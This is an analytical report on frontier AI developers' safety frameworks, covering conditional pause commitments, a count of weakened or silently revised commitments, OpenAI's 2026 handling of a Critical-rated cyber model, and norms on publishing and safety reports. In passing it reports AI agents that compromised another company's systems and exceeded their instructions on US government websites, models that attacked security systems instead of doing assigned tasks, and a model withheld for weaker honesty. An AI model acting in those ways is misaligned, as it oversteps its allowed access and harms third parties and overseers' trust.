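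A conditional promise works better. If B knows that A will pause only as long as B does, B has to choose between a joint pause worth 3 and a race worth 1. B should therefore pause, and A loses nothing by making the promise.

The difficulty is that A has to know what B is doing. Suppose B pretends to pause but keeps training in secret, and inspectors have a probability *q* of catching it early enough for A to resume. B gets 1 if caught and 4 if not, so on average it gets 4(1 − *q*) + *q* = 4 − 3*q*. Honestly pausing would get it 3, so cheating is worse for B only if *q* is more than one third. With no inspection, B gets 4 by cheating and so does better than by pausing. If inspectors succeed half the time, cheating gets it only 2.5, so even imperfect inspection can give B a reason to keep its word.

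Anthropic's remaining promises take the right form, but there are no inspectors to check them. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the promises' conditions apply. Secrecy makes checking harder still. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed the nonprofit much confidential evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That is a reasonable aim for a competitor. The arrangement also suggests how verification might work, with an inspector who sees the evidence and tells rivals only whether the company kept its word.

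### Where the payoff table may be wrong

The table assumes that both companies would like a joint pause. Karnofsky doubts this, and thinks some developers close behind the leaders would treat any pause as a chance to catch up. If B values a race at 3.5 because it expects to win, it will turn down a joint pause worth 3. Only an outside penalty, not a conditional promise from A, could change its mind.

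The table may also overstate how much a company loses by pausing alone. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic said it would hold back its next frontier model for six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei was prepared to wait longer if he was not satisfied by January. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

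If pausing alone were worth 2 to A instead of 0, A would pause even if B went ahead, because going ahead too would be worth only 1. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives one reason a company might benefit from restraint. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then almost always take more interest in it.

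However, a single day's share price is weak evidence, and six weeks is a short time. Anthropic also only delayed a model's release, which costs the company much less than ceasing to train new ones. Amodei still calls a general halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", although he wants a slower pace. The delay does show that a company can hold a model back after giving up its general promise to do so. Since April, Anthropic has stated explicitly in its policy that it may pause even when it has no duty to, and by July the policy said that it would "strongly consider" doing so. The decision now depends mostly on the judgment of whoever runs the company.

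### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI added its own escape clause in April 2025, when it rewrote its Preparedness Framework. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

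OpenAI's clause is tighter than Anthropic's 2024 clause in one useful respect. Anthropic could act on a belief that a rival was about to cross a threshold, while OpenAI has to wait for a release, which everyone can see. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the rival's safeguards are comparable. In terms of the game, the clause lets a company proceed once the other has. It doesn't require OpenAI to tighten its rules again if the rival later improves its safeguards.

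OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, graded models from low to critical in each risk category and allowed release only if a model scored medium or below with safeguards in place. The 2025 version kept only the levels High and Critical, and it stopped treating persuasion as a category of catastrophic risk, leaving it to the company's other policies. A shorter list of thresholds is easier to apply, but the framework no longer has one for models that become dangerously good at manipulating people.

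Google DeepMind made its commitments conditional early. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, was openly exploratory. The February 2025 revision recommended a security level for each dangerous capability, but described some of the measures as advice to the whole industry and said that Google's adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted them too. Anthropic made a similar distinction a year later and was criticized far more for it, probably because it had originally promised more.

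Google has also widened its framework. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, a few months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework, and it extended its safety reviews to some models it uses only internally.

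## How often commitments weaken, and one that was enforced

When Google added its threshold for harmful manipulation, it also removed a number from its threshold for AI research. The wording changed from "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" to a mention of only "historical rates". This makes it harder to say how much acceleration would count, although Google's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

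Zhu traced every commitment through twelve revisions of safety frameworks at seven companies. This avoids relying on individual examples, which could be selected to argue either that the frameworks are decaying or that they are improving. About three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them, and the companies' own explanations left out most of what had changed.

### How Zhu counted the changes

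Zhu collected every public version of the frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit. Seven had issued more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, looking in each later version for the counterpart of every commitment in the earlier one. Zhu counted as a commitment any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, however loosely. The comparison produced 710 entries, of which 173 were new commitments.

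Each old commitment was then classified as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated. "Relocated" means it survives only in a companion document or a list of non-binding recommendations. A change counted only if it altered the commitment's scope or threshold, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. In its first framework, for example, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The 2025 version has only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation.

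Zhu then sorted the material changes by whether the company's own account announced them fully, in part or not at all. The silent revision rate is the share of changes that the account missed, and it comes in two forms:

- Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes between version 2.2 and version 3.0. It announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not identify 27. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is 58 out of 86, or 67%. The lenient rate, which counts only the 27 unidentified changes, is 31%. Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping its promise to pause, so that change counts as announced. It did not mention that it was also dropping a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

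### What the companies changed and what they announced

Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of the changes.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict silent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, first version to second | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
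| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |

Together these revisions made 392 material changes, of which 64% were unannounced on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them, so they have no rate of unannounced changes.

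The gap between 64% and 30% comes from partial announcements, such as a note that some safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive. A reader who sees that note knows where to look but still has to compare the old and new texts. A regulator's staff can do that in an afternoon, but most journalists and customers won't.

Longer explanations did little to help. Accounts that listed more separate changes tended to miss fewer, although eight revisions are too few to establish this firmly. A redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked, does work. Zhu traced one revision that had a redline, Anthropic's 3.0 to 3.1, and the redline showed all five material changes, while the changelog and version history that Anthropic published with it fully identified only three. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest.

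### Three quarters of what?

Zhu found that 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments, or 75%, weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure excludes the many commitments that did not change. Of the about 537 existing commitments, not counting 173 additions, 43% got weaker, 43% stayed materially the same and 14% got stronger.

Counting each addition as a gain lowers the weakened share of all material changes from 75% to 48%. Neither figure is obviously right. Some additions are substantial, like Anthropic's Risk Reports, but a company could also add ten minor promises in the same revision that removes its most important one. Meta alone accounts for 57 of the 173 additions.

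The count also gives every commitment the same weight, so dropping a pause commitment and narrowing a monitoring procedure are one weakening each. The 75% therefore measures how often companies loosened their promises, but it is a poor measure of how much protection was lost. Zhu also codes mixed changes as weakenings, which raises the figure slightly. Without the mixed changes, it is 70%.

Zhu had no other industry to compare with, so nobody knows whether 75% is unusual. In Gravey and Jordan's study of European environmental laws, losses were less common than gains, whereas gains were the rarest outcome in the AI frameworks. This contrast is only suggestive, because the two studies count different things and environmental laws have defenders in parliaments and courts. It fits Mahoney and Thelen's expectation that rules are easier to cut when nobody can veto the change.

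### Language models did much of the coding

A Claude model first coded the 710 entries using Zhu's written rules. Zhu then checked 244 of them, had the model repeat the work three times, and re-examined 249 entries where any repeat differed from the existing codes. No other person coded the documents independently. Anthropic makes Claude and is one of the companies whose promises were coded, so the coding could be biased in its favor, although Anthropic's largest revision came out slightly worse than average.

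Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a commitment had weakened, but much less on whether the company had announced the change. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, they scored about 0.6 on announcements, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over whether an announcement was full or partial.

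On the sample, the strict silent rate was 58% with Zhu's codes and 52% and 55% with the two models' codes, so the choice of coder changed the result by several points but didn't reverse it. How changes are counted matters more. If all the changes in one section of a framework count as a single change, the overall strict rate drops from 64% to 49%. "Roughly half to two thirds" is probably a safer summary than 64%.

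### Why the silence looks like decoupling

Companies were quieter about bad news.

| Type of change | Unannounced on the strict reading |
|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or relocated | 130 of 187 (70%) |
| Added | 94 of 151 (62%) |
| Strengthened | 28 of 54 (52%) |

Zhu uses this pattern to choose between two explanations. The first is Vaughan's structural secrecy, in which the division of labour keeps people from seeing the whole. The people who write a changelog describe the changes they had in mind and miss smaller edits, but the edits they miss should be as likely to strengthen a promise as to weaken it. The second is decoupling, in which a company keeps its rules partly for show, so it has a reason to advertise what it adds and say less about what it loosens. The unannounced edits tend to weaken promises, which fits decoupling better.

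The same tendency appears in seven of the eight revisions, so it is less likely to be the work of one company. The exception is Anthropic's first major rewrite, which contained only ten strengthenings. Still, the evidence is not overwhelming. Companies did not fully announce about half of their improvements. That is hard to explain as image management, and it suggests that much of the silence is ordinary inattention. Zhu also declines to infer intent, because people who write a changelog may just be proud of the new measures they worked on.

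The argument has another gap because Zhu compared companies' rules with the companies' descriptions of them, whereas decoupling is a difference between a company's rules and its conduct. A company might quietly loosen a rule but keep following the old version, or leave a rule unchanged and ignore it.

### Weak promises to begin with

A company that promised little in its framework has little to weaken. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve companies' frameworks total scores from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Cohere had issued no second version for Zhu to trace, so it isn't included in the 75%. Anthropic accounts for 103 of the 230 weakenings.

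Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. Companies could therefore do much better using methods the industry already has, so the low scores are not fully explained by a standard that is unrealistic for a young industry. The gap was largest in governance, where borrowing from other industries should be easiest. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers not yet identified.

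Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and used the texts as they stood in 2025. Anthropic's 34% score therefore applies to a policy the company has since replaced.

The Future of Life Institute concluded in its Summer 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, with some citing what competitors might do. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, and it uses the index to urge Anthropic to reverse the change it made in version 3.0. One of the seven panellists who graded the companies heads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Anyone can still check the finding against the published texts, but the word "voided" and the low grades reflect a view about what companies owe the public.

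Meta's case shows that counting changes can give a different result from judging one promise, because a framework can improve in most respects while its most important clause gets worse. By Zhu's count, Meta's 2026 revision strengthened slightly more commitments than it weakened and added dozens more. The institute moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth in the same index that lists it among the companies retreating on pauses.

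The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026. Two months later, OpenAI had to decide whether to apply one of the remaining promises.

### What OpenAI stopped in the summer of 2026

Zhu counts 30 commitments that OpenAI weakened, removed or relocated when it rewrote its *Preparedness Framework* in 2025, and two that it strengthened. The new version nevertheless requires adequate safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

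On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests. It was already dealing with the aftermath of the July Hugging Face incident, in which a different model's agents had compromised another company's systems.

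OpenAI's own posts describe what followed as several overlapping stoppages, each covering only part of its work, although news headlines called it a pause in training.

| What OpenAI stopped | Reason it gave | What resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The July incident | Limited code execution returned "fairly quickly", and OpenAI cleared the rest case by case |
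| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, for two weeks | The incident, and in one post also Astra's possible abilities | Smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
| Astra work that did not meet new security requirements, from August 7 | The Critical threshold | Work that met the requirements, though many runs were still on hold on August 18 |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The incident and Astra's abilities | The run restarted on August 28 |

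Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI reported the two-week pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, and the restart of the large run in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1. On September 1 it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI has not given exact start and end dates for the pause.

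Other research and work on customer products continued during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Still, OpenAI wrote that the pause caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored. Unlike the two-week pause, this need for extra computing power will last as long as OpenAI keeps the monitoring.

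### From a possible Critical rating to release

OpenAI confirmed on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. In the same post, it judged the safeguards good enough for release. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

OpenAI did have evidence of improvement. In a test of jailbreaks meant to get help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best public model at the time, refused 59%. Another test gave models a hard task and the chance to attack security systems instead of doing it. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI also restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to selected users.

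But OpenAI designed these tests, ran them and decided what result was good enough. A refusal rate of 91.5% means about one request in twelve got past the model, leaving other filters to catch it. The 2025 framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which gives management much more discretion to approve them than the fixed limit of 2023 did.

### Was it the threshold or the incident?

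OpenAI's explanation for the slowdown changed slightly. On August 18 it cited both the incident and Astra's test results. On September 1 it wrote that the two-week pause had followed the incident and was meant to harden its training systems. Reporters also differed. Seetharaman, writing for Reuters, and Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the incident had prompted the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) linked the new safety practices to the findings about Astra.

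The order of events suggests that the incident, rather than the threshold, prompted the pause. OpenAI halted its riskiest research runs immediately after the incident, weeks before anyone concluded that Astra might be Critical. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, also dates the first halt in model development to July. If that was the two-week pause, the threshold cannot have triggered it.

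The scope of the new rules also suggests that OpenAI was responding to the incident, which had shown it that its monitoring had gaps. OpenAI now required monitoring whenever it used tools in training or testing a model at least as capable as Sol. The Critical threshold does not explain that requirement, because OpenAI had rated Sol only High.

Some measures seem to come from the threshold rather than the incident. Astra played no part in the incident, so OpenAI's reason for treating it more strictly than other models was its test results. From August 7, OpenAI monitored every use of Astra with tools, not just training and tests, and paused any Astra work that fell short of the new security standard. OpenAI did this when it was only possible that Astra had reached the threshold. Management could arguably have waited for confirmation, which came more than three weeks later, because the framework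 applies when a model "reaches" the threshold.

Most likely, the incident stopped training in general, while the threshold kept some of the Astra work stopped for longer and set conditions for Astra's release. This still counts as enforcement, because the framework requires safeguards during development rather than a complete halt, and OpenAI stopped the work that lacked them. Axios reported on August 7 that the framework required the slowdown.

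The incident may also have made the promise easier to keep. Engineers were already rebuilding OpenAI's research systems when the Astra results arrived, so much of the delay and expense would have occurred anyway. Ignoring a Critical result would also have been unusually risky while the public was watching. The promise would be much harder to keep if a threshold were crossed when public attention was low and a launch date was approaching.

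Anthropic is a rough comparison. In February it gave up its general promise to pause, and in mid-August it insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. But by early September it had disclosed that it, too, had temporarily paused some advanced training because of concerns about rogue agents, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). An alarming incident can evidently stop some training at a company that has dropped such a promise, so it is harder to attribute the wider pause to OpenAI's threshold.

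### A rule applied after its team was broken up

OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra roughly a week after it reportedly disbanded the Preparedness team, which had been responsible for applying the framework. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, but both sides agree that by then different leaders were handling different dangers.

This could mean that the rule had become part of how OpenAI works and no longer depended on one team. The cybersecurity testers still knew what Critical meant and still reported that Astra might have reached it. It could also mean that the reorganisation was too recent to have had any effect, since the same people were probably running tests they had prepared before it. Astra was also a fairly easy case for the new structure, because the danger lay within a single subject. A model that was dangerous only through a combination of abilities would show whether anyone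 was still putting the results together.

Under the framework, management also makes the final decision. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. In July, the Future of Life Institute had recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule the group. OpenAI's posts about Astra do not name who made the decision or mention any disagreement, and the leaders may never have wanted to overrule the group in August.

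### The cancelled successor

OpenAI stopped twice more that autumn, and a capability threshold does not appear to have been the reason either time. On September 25 it paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. Four weeks later it announced that it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This pause may have lasted about twice as long as the summer one.

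On September 28, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called this a delay, but *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the company would work on future models instead, which means this model's release was canceled. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it did worse on honesty and on staying within its limits.

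Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She meant a standard of behaviour. OpenAI's High and Critical levels measure capability, and even a less capable model can be deceptive. OpenAI therefore gave up a valuable launch although no capability threshold required it to. It did so three days after pausing training and one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

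The cancellation arguably shows more caution than the Astra pause, since the cancelled model was nearly ready to sell. But it is weaker evidence that written thresholds work, because if management had decided that the model was honest enough, no outsider could have pointed to a capability level that it had crossed.

In its August 18 post, OpenAI also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring the new safeguards together across training and release. The revision could turn the summer's emergency measures into standing rules, but it will also reopen the clause on safeguards during development, soon after OpenAI learned how burdensome that clause is to follow. Zhu's figures are a reason for readers to compare the two versions themselves, unless OpenAI publishes a copy with the changes marked.

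## Publication norms: openness, withholding and safety reports

Nearly everything outsiders know about how OpenAI handled Astra comes from posts that OpenAI chose to publish. Thresholds, teams and committees operate inside a company, so what the company publishes determines how much of their work anyone else can check. People often treat three separate publishing norms as one.

| Norm | What a developer does | Who benefits | How a company breaks it |
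|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Publishes its research so that others can use and check it | Other researchers, including rivals | Delays or blocks papers |
| Withholding | Keeps back what would help someone do harm | Potential victims | Cites danger to protect trade secrets |
| Safety reporting | Publishes a system card with each model | Users, regulators and the public | Publishes the card late, thin or not at all |

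A company can get better at one of these while it gives up another, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

### OpenAI's promise and its reservation

When Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015, they said its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" their papers and code. But a few weeks later, Ilya Sutskever wrote privately to Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that in the meantime, sharing everything was useful for recruiting. OpenAI released the email in 2024, during its dispute with Musk.

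OpenAI publicly qualified its promise to publish in its Charter of April 2018. It said it was publishing most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future, while sharing safety and policy research would become more important. This was layering, because OpenAI added an exception, which did not mention competition, and left the general promise in place.

OpenAI first made prominent use of staged release in February 2019, with a text generator called GPT-2. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), but OpenAI released only a version about a twelfth of that size because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

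Many researchers thought the danger was exaggerated and complained that they could not check OpenAI's results. Two recent graduates published their own replica of the full model in August, so the delay could not have held back a determined group for long. But OpenAI designed the restriction well. It named the danger, published a paper on the method, released the model in stages and explained why it was ending the restriction.

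### How a safety exception turns into commercial secrecy

OpenAI's GPT-4 report of March 2023 gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Sutskever told The Verge at the time that competition was the more important reason, though he expected that to change. OpenAI published a long system card on GPT-4's dangers the same day, so its safety reporting increased even as it became less open.

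Mahoney and Thelen would call this change to the exception "conversion", because OpenAI was using a rule about danger for a second purpose. Conversion is easy here because the people who decide whether a paper is dangerous work for a company that gains from secrecy, and outsiders cannot check the decision without seeing the paper. Reviewers assigned to catch dangerous research can start noting commercial harm as well, and later block papers for commercial harm alone.

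Google DeepMind's vetting of papers is an example of such a review driven mainly by commercial concerns. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the lab had introduced tougher reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, writes that the aim was to keep competitors from benefiting. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that current and former employees said some papers could not be published at all. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research.

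Most troubling, researchers said DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Publishing a finding that Google's model is worse than a rival's would harm only Google. Attackers might use a published flaw in OpenAI's model, but DeepMind could reduce that risk by telling OpenAI first and publishing once the flaw was fixed.

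Limits on publishing also played a part when Timnit Gebru left Google and Miles Brundage left OpenAI. None of these disputes is fully public, and a manager may have had good scientific objections to a paper. But a commercial review is especially likely to flag safety research, because much of that research shows that a company's own product can go wrong.

When a company restricts publication, researchers can punish it by leaving. According to figures Nolan reports from Zeki Data, which tracks technical staff, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder says the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. Current and former staff also mentioned rivals' pay, low morale and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, so nobody can say how much the rules contributed.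 If the researchers who leave are the ones who care about publishing, the company also loses the people best placed to defend openness.

### Does secrecy protect the public?

Companies have a serious argument for publishing less than they did in 2015. They can't take back a method once they publish it, and models are now far more dangerous in the wrong hands than GPT-2 was. A developer that explains how it trained a powerful model also helps careless rivals catch up, which may leave everyone less time to prepare safeguards. The strength of this argument depends on what the company withholds.

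| Information | Would it help an attacker? | Would it help a rival? | Would it help outsiders judge safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they can run their own tests |
| A working way past the safeguards | Yes, until someone fixes it | Slightly | Yes |
| Training method | Indirectly | Yes | Somewhat |
| Summary of dangerous-capability tests | Rarely | Slightly | Yes |
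| Names of outside testers and dates of their tests | No | No | Yes |

The argument is strong for weights and for unfixed flaws, and very weak for the last two rows. Training methods are harder to judge, because safety and commercial reasons both favour secrecy. Outsiders can't settle the matter by looking at a company's motives, but they can learn something from whether it is willing to show the material to somebody else. For example, Anthropic let METR see confidential evidence that it would not publish.

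Companies accepted a similar arrangement in the commitments they made at Seoul in 2024. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) explains that a company could withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or "divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit to society. It was then supposed to share those details with its home government. The exception explicitly covers trade secrets, and the company itself judges what is disproportionate.

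Companies also have a legal reason to say little about their training data, even if disclosure would help neither criminals nor competitors. They face copyright lawsuits over the material they train on, and Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion.

### Three safety reports in 2025

In July 2023, Google and OpenAI pledged at the White House to publish a safety report for every major public release more powerful than the current state of the art. xAI did not join that pledge, but it signed the Seoul commitments, which also called for public information about risk assessments. In 2025, each of the three companies released a prominent model without a system card.

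| Model | Release | Safety report | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | Six pages about three weeks later, and a longer report in late June | The release was a preview, and fuller documentation would follow |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | None planned | It was "not a frontier model" |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | A card last updated on August 20 | xAI did not answer questions about it |

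Google told reporters on April 2 that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It had published a short model card by April 17, which one governance expert called "meager", according to Kahn and Nolan in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the safety promises it made in Seoul. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that Google said it was keeping those promises and that Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the model. In April, Google had not answered when reporters asked whether the British or US government institutes had tested it.

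OpenAI's explanation is easier to defend. AllSides (2025) reproduces the statement OpenAI gave TechCrunch about GPT-4.1, and OpenAI added that its reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. The 2023 pledge covered only models that advanced the state of the art, so GPT-4.1 arguably fell outside it. But OpenAI decided what "frontier" meant, and a model can bring new risks without topping the benchmarks, for example by being much cheaper to run. OpenAI had also published the card for Deep Research weeks after releasing it, even though that tool extended what its products could do.

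xAI's case was the worst of the three. Musk's team presented Grok 4 in an hour-long demonstration, which Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4* (2025) describes, a day after an earlier version of Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the new model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless", according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated six weeks after the launch, the company finally described its approach to malicious use and loss of control.

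A company that publishes a model's card late may still have run its tests, but people use the model for weeks without knowing the results, and any outside criticism comes too late to affect the release.

### Safety reports in 2026

xAI has become quicker. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, covers malicious use and loss of control and includes tests on weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation. The company launched Grok 4.5 on July 8, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) bears the date July 14, with a revision on July 20. The gap had shrunk from six weeks to six days. California's reporting duties took effect between the two launches and are a likely reason, though embarrassment over Grok 4 may also have played a part.

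The dispute over OpenAI's safety reports has moved from whether they exist to what they contain. The company published a safety overview when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports this as a possible breach of the law, but it remains an allegation. A missing assessment is harder to notice than a missing report, because someone has to compare the report with the company's framework.

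Companies write system cards when they release a model, so the cards can also miss risks that arise earlier. The Hugging Face incident began in a test inside OpenAI, before any launch would have prompted a card. A company that keeps its strongest model for its own use may never publish a card for it. Anthropic's Risk Reports instead follow a schedule and cover some unreleased models. OpenAI did disclose Astra's possible hacking abilities before release, but because of an alarming test result rather than a regular schedule.

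### Ten points up or down: reading the Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. In the latest edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and the pay of data workers. Another 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use after release.

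| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports, often with new information |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports, and researchers compiled information on the other six |

These averages rise and then fall sharply, but the method changed each time. In 2024, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. If each of those had earned a point, the 2024 average would have been about 41 without them. Much of the improvement therefore came from asking companies for reports.

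Wan, Klyman and colleagues then rewrote the indicators for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and Stanford CRFM acknowledges in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that this made several of them harder to meet. They also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which all scored low. Without those four companies, the 2025 average is 49, so they account for roughly half of the apparent fall.

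Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the six companies scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, and last and second to last in 2025. Harder indicators would lower every company's score, so they don't easily explain such a reversal. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in the last year.

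The total is a poor guide to safety reporting, though. Only five indicators cover risks directly, including whether the company tested for them before release and who else tested for them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reproduces a breakdown in which Anthropic and OpenAI each met three of the five, Google and Meta each met one, and xAI met none. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, had twice OpenAI's total but met only two. The indicators also measure what companies disclose, not how well they test, so a company could score well by describing careless tests thoroughly.

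Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that scores depend mostly on how much each company cares about transparency, and less on industry-wide incentives. If so, a change of leadership or strategy can undo years of disclosure.

### No owner and no due date

A product launch has a date, a manager and expected revenue. Suppose a model is ready on Tuesday but its system card needs ten more days. Waiting would lose the company ten days of sales, while launching without the card might bring a few critical articles. Unless someone has the job of refusing to launch without the card, the manager will probably launch on Tuesday, and may sincerely intend to publish the card soon.

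The pledges did not state how soon after release a report was due, so Google could call its report "forthcoming" and later maintain that it had kept its promises. The pledges are just as vague about which releases require a report. A company can call a release to the whole public a preview, or decide that a model is not at the frontier, and no outside body has to agree.

Delays can also become normal in Vaughan's sense. Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025) notes that Google's previous report on dangerous capabilities had appeared in June 2024, for a model announced that February. After that wait, a three-week delay may have seemed short. Faster releases make the same delay worse. If a company replaces its best model every 12 weeks and each card is three weeks late, the public lacks a report on the newest model a quarter of the time. If it replaces the model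 every six weeks under the same norm, that rises to half the time.

The British lawmakers asked Google to commit to a set timetable and to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. That would settle when a model card is due, but Google could still meet the deadline with a thin six-page card. Somebody also has to be responsible for the contents, with the authority to delay the launch until the card covers what the company promised. David Robinson oversaw many of OpenAI's reports, but his complaints about the pace of launches suggest that putting someone in charge is not enough.

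## When reforms support one another: theory and evidence from other industries

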